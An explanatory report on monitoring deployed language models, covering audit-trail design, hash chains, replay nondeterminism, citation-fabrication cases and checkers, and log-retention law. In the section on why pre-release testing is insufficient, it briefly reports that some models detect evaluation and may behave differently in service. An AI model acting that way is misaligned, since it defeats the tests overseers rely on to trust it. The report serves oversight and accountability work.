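# Audit trails, hallucination detection and bias monitoring for deployed language models

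## What records and checks surround a deployed language model?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a probable continuation of what came before. This process does not guarantee that a sentence is true or that a cited book exists. Organisations that deploy a model therefore keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the system did and who authorised it. They also test for hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the model's source does not support. They compile statistics on how the system treats different groups of people, and they have staff read some of the output. The provider, which supplies the system after developing it or having it developed, shares this work with the deployer, which uses the system in its own operations.

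### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that did not exist. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem after coming across an unfamiliar book credited to a law professor, on a subject outside the professor's field.

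The fabricated material was added at the last step. In a letter of 2 September 2025, included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte explained that its team finished the analysis, then gave AI tools its source list and draft citations, with a prompt to complete them according to a style guide. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

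The department had looked at the footnotes too. Three days before the report's date, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in eleven footnotes and some page-number problems. The list appears in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*. A link check could not have found the invented works, because the footnotes citing them had no links.

Searching for every reference in a library catalogue, a journal's contents page or a court database before release would have found them. The same files hold the results of such a search, done only after a journalist's enquiry on 22 August. Each reference is marked "Accurate" or "Review required", and more than 40 entries for the final report are marked "Review required". Some of these have trivial faults, such as a misspelt name, while others carry the note "Unable to locate" or "does not exist". The check was also inconsistent, as it flagged the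 wrong number for a 2017 Ombudsman's report in three footnotes but missed the same error in two others.

A lookup also shows only whether a work exists. Deloitte proposed to replace one invented book, which the report had cited in six footnotes at different pages, with a single real chapter and no page numbers. A lookup can confirm that the chapter exists, but not that it supports all six passages. Deloitte and the journalist also disagreed about a real article that the report had cited under an invented title. The journalist said in an enquiry that the article argued against the position it was cited to support, and Deloitte called that reading "misguided".

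The letters in a separate DEWR bundle, *Documents released under FOI*, also show a dispute about records. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but it complained on 8 September that nobody had told it that AI had caused the citation errors. Deloitte, however, had written to the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause. A log of which tool had worked on which footnotes would have settled from the start whether AI caused the errors. DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to a Greens press release (2025), finance officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded that sum, which was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier account of a review that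 followed company policy.

*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar, later case, in which an A$166,000 study of university mergers for Western Australia also cited non-existent references. Guardian Australia found that the study also gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they added up to A$659 million. Looking up the references would have revealed that the sources didn't exist, but it wouldn't have caught the incorrect total.

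### Why testing before release is not enough

Somebody could in principle have checked the one document Deloitte's tools produced line by line, but a model in daily service produces far more text than anyone can read. The natural response is to test the model thoroughly before launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests, though valuable, leave a gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the study in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

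One reason is that the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If an assistant gets a question right 99 times in 100, it will nearly always pass a test that includes the question only once. Over 100,000 answers a month, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 wrong answers.

Inputs also change. Customers phrase questions in ways that no tester thought of, and an insurer rewrites its policies or receives a kind of claim that wasn't in its test set. Engineers use "drift" to mean either such a shift in the data or the decline in performance that may follow. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked how to detect when a model "becomes stale".

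A deployed assistant combines a model with standing instructions, a search index and filters, and the deployer often rents several of these parts. Attendees described difficulty "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and vetting new features in products already in use. If a vendor updates a model without changing its name, the deployer's test results are for a system it no longer runs. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service.

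The study draws on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees from a wider consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the study elsewhere gives a total of over 250. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects.

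The study's central finding is that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms for monitoring are still "nascent". Practitioners reported that they had no trusted standard for what to measure, that logs were scattered across many machines, and that human reviewers could not keep pace with a growing service. Some did not know what to do when they found an anomaly. The attendees' quotations come from notes, the literature stops at June 2025, and the study did not test any monitoring method. It is good evidence that practitioners lack methods they trust, but it provides little evidence about how well any particular method works. According to the literature it reviews, usable methods may already exist in research that goes by another name.

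### The four parts, and when each one runs

For example, an insurer (the deployer) might buy a model from a provider and use it in an assistant that does two jobs. The assistant answers customers' questions about their policies using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and the model then answers from them. It also drafts recommendations to pay or refuse claims, and a claims handler makes the decision. Together, the two jobs produce 100,000 outputs a month.

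| Part | Question it can answer | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | What did the system receive, fetch and produce, and who authorised it? | Throughout every request |
| Source and hallucination checks | Does the cited source exist, and does it support the answer? | Before the user sees the answer if the check is quick enough, otherwise afterwards |
| Bias monitoring | Do results differ between groups, and does a sign of group membership change a result? | Afterwards, on many outputs together or on altered copies of past inputs |
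| Sampled human review | How often is the output wrong, including where no automatic check objected? | Afterwards, on a sample |

Operators have to log events as they happen, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a year later which version of a document the assistant fetched. They can make later tampering detectable by chaining the entries together with hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the entries' contents. However, logs only record wrong answers and do not prevent them.

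Only the source and hallucination checks can routinely stop a bad answer before it reaches the customer. Looking up a policy clause by its number takes a moment, so the insurer can do it while the customer waits. Slower checks use a judge model, a language model that grades language model outputs, or generate the answer several times to see whether the versions agree. Each extra call adds expense and delay. A deployer may therefore run the slow checks before sending an answer only where an error would be expensive, as with a refused claim, and run the rest overnight.

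Bias monitoring mostly has to wait until there are many cases to compare, however fast the computers are, because a single refusal cannot show that the assistant refuses one group more often than another. People also review a sample later to estimate how the whole service is doing. As a separate safeguard, the claims handler decides on each draft before the customer hears anything.

### What the checks are looking for

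An answer can be false or ungrounded, and these are different faults. A statement is grounded if the documents the model was given or cites support it, whether or not those documents are right. Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant about their excess, the part of a loss the customer must pay, and the correct figure is $500. If the search fetches last year's policy and the assistant answers $250 from it, the answer is grounded but false. If the search fetches nothing relevant and the assistant says $500 anyway, the answer is true but ungrounded. A check that compares answers with fetched documents will pass the first answer and flag the second, though only the first misleads the customer. The insurer has to fix the first fault in its document store and the second in the model's behaviour.

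A fabricated source is a citation to a work, case or page that does not exist, or a citation whose details match no real source. The Deloitte report cited books that do not exist and a real article under an invented title.

Bias can likewise mean unequal outcomes or unequal treatment. Outcomes are unequal when results differ between groups, for instance when the assistant recommends paying 70% of younger customers' claims and 60% of older customers'. Treatment is unequal when the assistant would have made a different recommendation on the same claim if the customer had belonged to another group. Outcomes may differ without unequal treatment because older customers more often file claims that their policies exclude. Unequal treatment can also go unseen in the monthly statistics, since an assistant that judges one group's claims too harshly may still recommend paying them at the same rate as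 others if they are stronger on average. Comparing payment rates therefore cannot prove unequal treatment or rule it out.

### How to measure a detector

A detector is any automatic method that flags an output as probably wrong, ungrounded or biased. Five measures describe how well it works.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of all outputs that are truly bad |
| Recall | The share of truly bad outputs that the detector flags |
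| False-positive rate | The share of good outputs that the detector wrongly flags |
| Precision | The share of flagged outputs that are truly bad |
| AUROC | The probability that the detector scores a random bad output above a random good one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect |

Recall and precision are easy to confuse, and the gap between them can be enormous. Suppose that 2% of the insurer's 100,000 monthly outputs contain something fabricated, and that its detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Of the 2,000 bad outputs, the detector flags 1,800 and misses 200. Of the 98,000 good outputs, it flags 9,800. That makes 11,600 flags, of which 1,800 are right:

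precision = 1,800 / (1,800 + 9,800) ≈ 16%

About five flags in six are false alarms. The detector is not a bad one; good outputs outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of the good outweighs nearly all of the bad. In general,

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If prevalence is 20%, the same detector's precision rises to 69%, and at 0.2% it falls below 2%. A vendor who tests the detector on a set in which half the answers are bad will measure a precision of 90%, which is accurate for that set but of little use to the insurer.

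AUROC does not show the problem because it is based on comparing one bad output with one good one, so it does not depend on how rare bad outputs are. If this detector answers only yes or no, and a tie counts as half, its AUROC is 0.90 even when most of its alarms are false.

Whether 16% precision is good enough depends on what the insurer does with flagged answers. If it blocks them all, it withholds 9,800 good answers a month. If a person spends three minutes reviewing each one, the work takes 580 hours a month. The benefit is that fabrications fall from 2% of all answers to about 0.2% of those that pass. To raise precision to 50% without losing recall, the insurer would need a false-positive rate of about 1.8%.

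This arithmetic assumes a known prevalence and recall, but the operator of a live service knows neither. The insurer sees only 11,600 flags and 88,400 passes. If it treats the flag rate as the error rate, it will report 11.6% when the true rate is 2%. Rao and colleagues list the lack of ground truth, meaning dependable labels of which outputs were right, among the main barriers to monitoring, because such labels often come late, cost a lot or never come. To learn how many fabrications the detector misses, people have to read answers that it passed. Only about one in 440 of those is bad, and reviewers miss some of the errors they read.

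## What must a log contain to reconstruct an answer later?

Suppose a customer asks their insurer's assistant on 3 March what excess applies to storm damage, and the assistant answers $250. In October a storm damages the customer's roof. The insurer deducts $500 from its payment, the customer complains, and an investigator has to find out what happened in March.

Several explanations fit the complaint. The search may have fetched last year's policy, in which the excess was $250. It may have fetched the current policy, which the model then misstated. An employee may have changed the answer, or the customer may misremember it. The insurer would need a different fix for each, and the investigator can tell these cases apart only if the system recorded the right items when it answered.

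| Item | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Question and earlier conversation | What the customer asked, and about which policy |
| Model version | Exactly which model wrote the answer |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) | Whether the instructions encouraged the mistake |
| Retrieved passages and their versions | Whether the model received last year's policy or this year's |
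| Sampling settings | How much chance entered into the choice of words |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the assistant looked up the customer's account, and what came back |
| Filter results | Whether a check flagged the answer before it went out |
| Output shown | What appeared on the customer's screen |
| Human edits | Whether an employee changed the text, and who it was |
| Approval of the configuration | Who put this combination of model, instructions and documents into service |

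Some of these items are easy to record in a form that is useless later. If the log identifies the passage only as section 4 of the home policy, the investigator will open section 4 in October and find the current text, with its excess of $500. To avoid this, the insurer can keep one copy of every version of every document and log a hash of the passage, which is enough to match it to the right copy. A filter or the website may cut or replace part of what the model wrote, so the insurer should record the output as it goes to the customer's screen. An empty field for human edits is ambiguous, because someone may have edited the answer without the edit being recorded.

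A manager approves a configuration once, perhaps weeks before a given answer, and it then applies to thousands of answers. Each answer's log entry must therefore include the configuration's identifier so that an auditor can find the approval entry.

### How to build the record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design with three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing software send out a structured record of each event, such as a new configuration going live or a filter blocking an answer. People who approve a release, waive a normal control or attest that the licences are in order also create events in this layer, entering their names, reasons and any conditions.

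The store layer appends all these events to one trail in chronological order. The use layer lets auditors check the trail for tampering, pull out every event for one deployment, compare two releases and export a set of events as evidence.

Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. It also has a free-form field for details, the hash of the previous event, its own hash and an optional signature. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment. Practitioners complained to Rao and colleagues that their logs were scattered across many machines, a problem that a common schema addresses. The schema also puts human decisions in the same sequence as technical events, so the investigator can see whether anyone approved the configuration before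 3 March.

The software that accompanies the paper is a proof of concept, a small Python library that covers part of the design. Its authors say it is not a full governance platform. When it logs a live request, it keeps hashes of the request and the response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview of the text. Nobody can recover an answer from its hash. If the customer saved a copy of the conversation, the insurer could hash that copy and check for a match, but a single extra space would make the comparison fail. To read the answer itself, the investigator would need a fuller log stored elsewhere, which the design allows.

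Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a tool that drafts doctors' notes. They leave for future studies how auditors would work with such a trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. So the paper is good evidence that engineers can add a trail to existing systems with modest effort, but it does not test whether the trail would settle a real dispute.

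A deployer can take the names for its technical fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to language models, where a "span" is the record of one operation from start to finish. The conventions include fields for the temperature, the random seed, the response identifier and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They also have separate fields for the model the deployer requested and the model that responded, and others for searches and tool calls.

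These fields omit some information needed to reconstruct the $250 answer. The conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but not its version. The fields for a model call also don't cover an employee's edit or a manager's approval.

The conventions also leave a larger gap on purpose, because software that follows them does not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Recording retrieved documents and the results of tool calls is optional too. OpenTelemetry explains that this content is sensitive and often large, and that recording it may cause problems with storage costs, regulation and access rights. An insurer that uses standard logging software with its default settings will therefore know in October which model responded on 3 March, at what time and at what length, but will have no record of the answer.

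Storage costs are a weak reason for this insurer. If each answer, with its instructions and passages, takes up 40 kilobytes, 100,000 answers a month come to 4 gigabytes, and a year of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Sensitivity is a much better reason. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span. In April 2026 its document still listed a common format for those references as a "TODO". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them as of 21 August. Field names may still change, so a deployer should also log which version of the conventions it used.

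### Detecting alterations with a hash chain

An employee who made the mistake behind the $250 answer might change the log to read $500. A hash chain makes this detectable. In the library by Ojewale and colleagues, each entry's hash depends on its contents and the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

The library computes hashes with SHA-256, a standard function that is too long to work through by hand. A toy rule shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100.

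| Entry | Number in entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager approves configuration 14 | 14 | 100 | 7 × 100 + 14 = 714 | 714 |
| 2. Assistant answers $250 | 250 | 714 | 7 × 714 + 250 = 5,248 | 248 |
| 3. Customer files complaint 31 | 31 | 248 | 7 × 248 + 31 = 1,767 | 767 |

An auditor verifies the chain by recalculating each hash and comparing it with the one in the file. If the employee changes 250 to 500 in the second entry, the auditor computes 7 × 714 + 500 = 5,498, which gives a hash of 498. The file has 248, so verification fails at entry 2.

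To avoid this, the employee might change entry 2's own hash to 498. Entry 2 now passes, but verification fails at entry 3, which still has 248 as its previous hash. To hide the change, the employee must recalculate the hashes in every later entry.

Under the toy rule, changing 250 to 1,250 would leave the hash at 248, so the auditor would not notice the change. SHA-256 is designed to make finding a different text with the same hash infeasible.

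Even with a strong hash function, the chain alone does not prevent three kinds of manipulation. In one, an employee who can write to the whole file recalculates the hashes. In the example, entry 3 gets a previous hash of 498 and its own hash becomes 517, and every step then passes verification. The only trace is that the chain now ends in 517 instead of 767, which an auditor can detect only with a separate record of the old value.

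An employee can also delete the last entries. If they delete the complaint, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. Replaying a bare chain would reveal entries missing from the middle, but not from the end.

Finally, the chain cannot detect an answer that a fault or deliberate bypass kept out of the log. It also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was recorded, because it preserves true and false entries alike.

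The paper mentions several stronger options, which cover different parts of the problem.

| Protection | Rewriting the whole file | Cutting off the end | Never recording an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Detects it if the forger lacks the signing key | No help | No help |
| Write-once storage | Prevents it for entries already in storage | Prevents it for entries already in storage | No help |
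| Outside timestamps | Detects changes to entries before the last timestamp | Detects the loss of entries before the last timestamp | No help |

The logging system can sign each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the secret key cannot sign a forged entry, but an administrator who controls the logging server may well have the key. Write-once storage prevents an entry from being overwritten or deleted until a set date, but it is only as strong as the restrictions on who can change its settings.

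To get outside timestamps, the insurer regularly sends its latest hash to an independent service, which records the hash and the time. Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so this one value commits the insurer to the whole history. If the service had received 767 in the example, the forged chain ending in 517 would not match. An employee can still change entries made after the last timestamp, so shorter intervals leave fewer answers exposed. At 100,000 answers a month, hourly timestamps leave up to about 140 exposed at any moment.

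The insurer can find missing events by checking its log against records that someone else keeps. For example, it can compare the number of answers in the log with the number of calls on the provider's invoice and investigate any difference. It can also prevent accidental gaps by programming the assistant to withhold each answer until the log has confirmed the entry, but then a fault in the log stops the whole service.

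### Why replaying the request may give a different answer

With a complete and unaltered log, the investigator might resend the request to see whether the answer is again $250. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model's random draw of each token favours the most probable ones. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should give the same text every time.

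In practice, rerunning a prompt at temperature zero often does not reproduce the original answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

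All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the text before it, so answers that differ at one point tend to differ more as they continue.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's calculations involve huge numbers of additions. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may add the numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. The resulting small differences in rounding usually have no effect, but they can reverse the ranking of two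 tokens that are almost equally probable.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on the same hardware and got results identical to the last digit. It concluded that the unpredictable order in which a processor's parallel parts finish, which many engineers blame for varying answers, is an incomplete explanation. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give exactly the same answers, so the customer's answer on 3 March depended slightly on how many other people were using the model at that moment, which the insurer has no way to log.

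Engineers can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version. Only the server operator can make this change, so an insurer that rents its model depends on the provider to offer it.

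A fixed random seed does not solve the problem either. It makes the random draws repeatable but has no effect on the numerical differences between batches (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) shows that changing the number or version of the processors can also significantly alter a model's responses. The effect is worst in models that reason at length before they answer, because a small early difference can grow over more text.

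A replay is more likely to reproduce a one-line answer about an excess than a page-long recommendation on a claim. The 102 identical tokens in the Feynman experiment suggest this, but if the model gave $250 and $500 nearly equal probability, even the short answers could differ at the first figure.

Over seven months, a bigger obstacle is probably that the provider updates the model without changing its name. In an example from Greptime (2026), a database company, a version dated 6 August 2024 answers a request for the general name "gpt-4o". The log therefore needs the names of both the model requested and the model that responded.

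A dated model name does not fully identify the system that produced an answer, because the provider can change the software and hardware that run the model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it supplies a "system fingerprint" with each response to help customers track such changes. An investigator who later gets a different fingerprint can tell that the system has changed, but cannot restore the old system.

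A single replay is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Repeating the request many times is more informative, particularly if the investigator varies one part of it. Suppose the log shows that the search fetched last year's policy. The investigator could send the logged request 100 times with that passage and 100 times with the current one. If nearly all the answers in the first set are $250 and nearly all in the second are $500, the passage probably explains the original answer. If both sets are mixed, the model is unreliable on this question. The investigator needs the full text of the request to run this test, and if the provider has withdrawn the old model, the result applies only to its replacement.

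### What a complete log leaves open

Even a perfect log does not show whether an answer was true. To know that $250 was wrong, the investigator has to look up the policy in force, which is easy here. Checking the answer would be harder if the assistant had recommended refusing the claim because the roof was already worn out, since no log entry can establish the roof's condition before the storm.

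A log also does not show why the model gave the answer. Ojewale and colleagues say that a trail provides traceability but "not causal explanation", because it shows the order of events but not whether one led to another. The model received last year's policy and then wrote $250, but it might have written $250 without any policy. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deployer can log that text, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

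### Privacy and the OpenAI preservation orders

The raw text that would settle the complaint is also the riskiest part of the log to keep. Customers tell an insurer about illnesses, burglaries and debts, and anyone who breaks into the log can read about them. Ojewale and colleagues advise deployers to keep personal content to a minimum, prefer metadata to raw text and log every access to the log itself. They also warn against using logs as a pretext for surveillance of staff or customers. The advice to limit raw text conflicts with the needs of the investigator, who can do little without it.

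A partial solution is to put only hashes in the chain and keep the text in a separate, encrypted store that few people can open. The insurer can then delete a customer's text on schedule or on request without breaking the chain. After deletion, the hash can still be used to check whether a copy kept by someone else matches the original.

Hashing alone does not make data anonymous, however. If a log contains the hash of an eight-digit policy number, an intruder with an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possible numbers in less than a minute and see which one matches. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

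Redaction means removing names, numbers and other identifying details before storing the text. It keeps more of the meaning than hashing does, but automatic redaction will miss some identifying details and remove other details that matter. For instance, a rule that removes every number would protect policy numbers but also delete the $250. The insurer could instead store the full text and redact it only when someone asks to see it. That preserves the evidence, but the insurer then has to hold all the sensitive data.

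Courts can also limit a company's control over its own logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and in May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Days later the court refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI objected that the order was an "overreach" and put users' privacy at risk.

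The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty as of 26 September 2025. By then, users' deleted conversations had been kept for about four months because of a lawsuit that did not involve them. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

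The next dispute was over who could read the logs. In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused to reconsider in December. Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how releasing de-identified logs under a protective order put users' privacy at risk. A district judge upheld the orders in January, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

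The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI in a motion of 9 July 2026. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting logs after the preservation order, and redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they became "unusable". OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of output logs for specific content, but the publishers say a company witness contradicted this under oath in April 2026.

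These are one side's allegations. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Whoever is right, a court can suspend a deletion schedule and order a company to hand over whatever it has kept, so a deployer like the insurer should allow for that in its promises to customers about deletion. The insurer fully controls only what it records in the first place. If it does keep logs, it should be able to search them and redact them without destroying their meaning, and it should work out how before a dispute begins.

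### What EU law will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, they must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article lists no fields for other systems, and it does not require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a more detailed standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

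Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. When the insurer rents a model, some of the logs will be on the provider's servers and some on its own. The contract should specify who keeps which logs and how to match the two sets of identifiers.

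These duties do not apply yet. The Act's rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden heavier than lawmakers expected. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

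The insurer's assistant may fall outside these rules. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, whereas the assistant answers questions about policies and drafts recommendations on claims. Even if the Act did apply, its six-month minimum would have allowed the insurer to delete the 3 March log entry for the $250 answer in early September, a month before the storm. Some laws require longer retention, such as Colorado's three-year record rule, but an insurer would do better to base the period on how long after an answer its customers can still make a claim or bring a complaint.

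## How can a system check that a cited source exists?

Checking that a source exists is easy when somebody has a complete list of the possible sources. The insurer wrote its own policies, so if its assistant cites clause 4.2 of the home policy, a program can search the document store and conclude that the clause doesn't exist if it isn't there. The check is harder if the assistant recommends refusing a roof claim and cites an engineering paper on how fast tiles wear out. Nobody has a complete list of papers, so a failed search may mean that the model invented the paper or that the search missed it.

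A system should look up a cited source rather than ask the model whether it exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers responded to the court's doubts by submitting copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had also generated those copies, which contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000.

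### From a reference to a result

A checker first splits the reference into fields: title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and any identifier. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that does this for the reference lists of PDF papers. Scanning errors, hyphens at line ends and unusual layouts can garble a title, and a search for a garbled title finds nothing. If every search fails, the checker uses a language model to extract the fields again, then repeats the searches. A deployer can avoid most of these errors by making its assistant output each citation as separate fields.

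The checker then looks up the identifier. Many journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's record. An unregistered code is suspicious, but a working one is only weak evidence that the cited source exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes a published AI paper that cited "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" with an identifier belonging to a different paper by other people. A reader who clicks the link sees a real paper and may not check further. The checker therefore has to compare the identifier's record with the reference.

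A web address that does not load may be invented or merely old. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of which are now outdated. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not load. The researchers looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of all addresses were invented, but the archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have existed. When three models could test their own links before answering, dead links fell below 1%, but the status of 10% to 20% of links remained unknown, often because websites blocked the automated visit.

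If the identifier is missing or doesn't show whether the source exists, the checker searches several databases by title and author. No database covers every work, so the result depends on how many databases must lack the work before the checker flags it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared three rules using the same title searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv.

| Flag the reference if | Recall | False-positive rate |
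|---|---|---|
| Any of the three databases lacks the title | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| At least two lack it | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| All three lack it | 0.251 | 0.049 |

The strictest rule wrongly flags few real works, but it catches only a quarter of the bad references, because many of them have a real title and an error in another field. To catch those, a checker has to compare the other fields too.

A search that fails to run is not evidence that a source doesn't exist. Databases limit how many requests a program can make and sometimes go down, so a checker that treats a failed request as "no record" will flag real works as missing. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs, 53.7% of references had at least one lookup that never finished. The share fell to 10.0% with proper access keys and a slower pace of requests.

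A general web search can find some works that are missing from the databases, but it can also return pages that cite an invented work. Ansari traced one fabricated citation to the reference list of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. A search for the fabricated title could find the preprint's old reference list, so a checker should look for a record of the work itself.

The last step is to compare the best match with the reference. Xu and colleagues use Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and require a similarity above 0.9. Suppose similarity is one minus the number of changes divided by the title's length. "Attention Is All You Want" differs from the real title, "Attention Is All You Need", by 4 characters out of 25, so its similarity is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84 and the checker rejects it. The same four-character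 change in a 60-character title gives 0.93, and the checker accepts it. A higher threshold would catch that change but also reject more real titles with typing errors.

Mismatches in author, venue and year also cause false alarms, because journals abbreviate their names, authors use initials, and a preprint may appear a year before the published version. After comparing the fields, the checker can return one of four results.

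| Result | Meaning | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Found | A record matches every field | The work exists, though it may not support the claim |
| Mismatch | A record matches some fields | A slip in the details, another version of the work, or a real identifier on an invented title |
| Not found | Every search ran and none found a match | An invented work, an unindexed work or a garbled title |
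| Not checked | A search failed to run | Anything |

### How accurate the checkers are

HALLMARK, which first appeared in July 2026, is a benchmark of 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, mostly from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The rest contain 14 types of error, from a placeholder author such as "John Doe" to an entirely invented paper with plausible details. Kim and colleagues made most of the bad references by altering real ones, and only 108 of them come from documented incidents.

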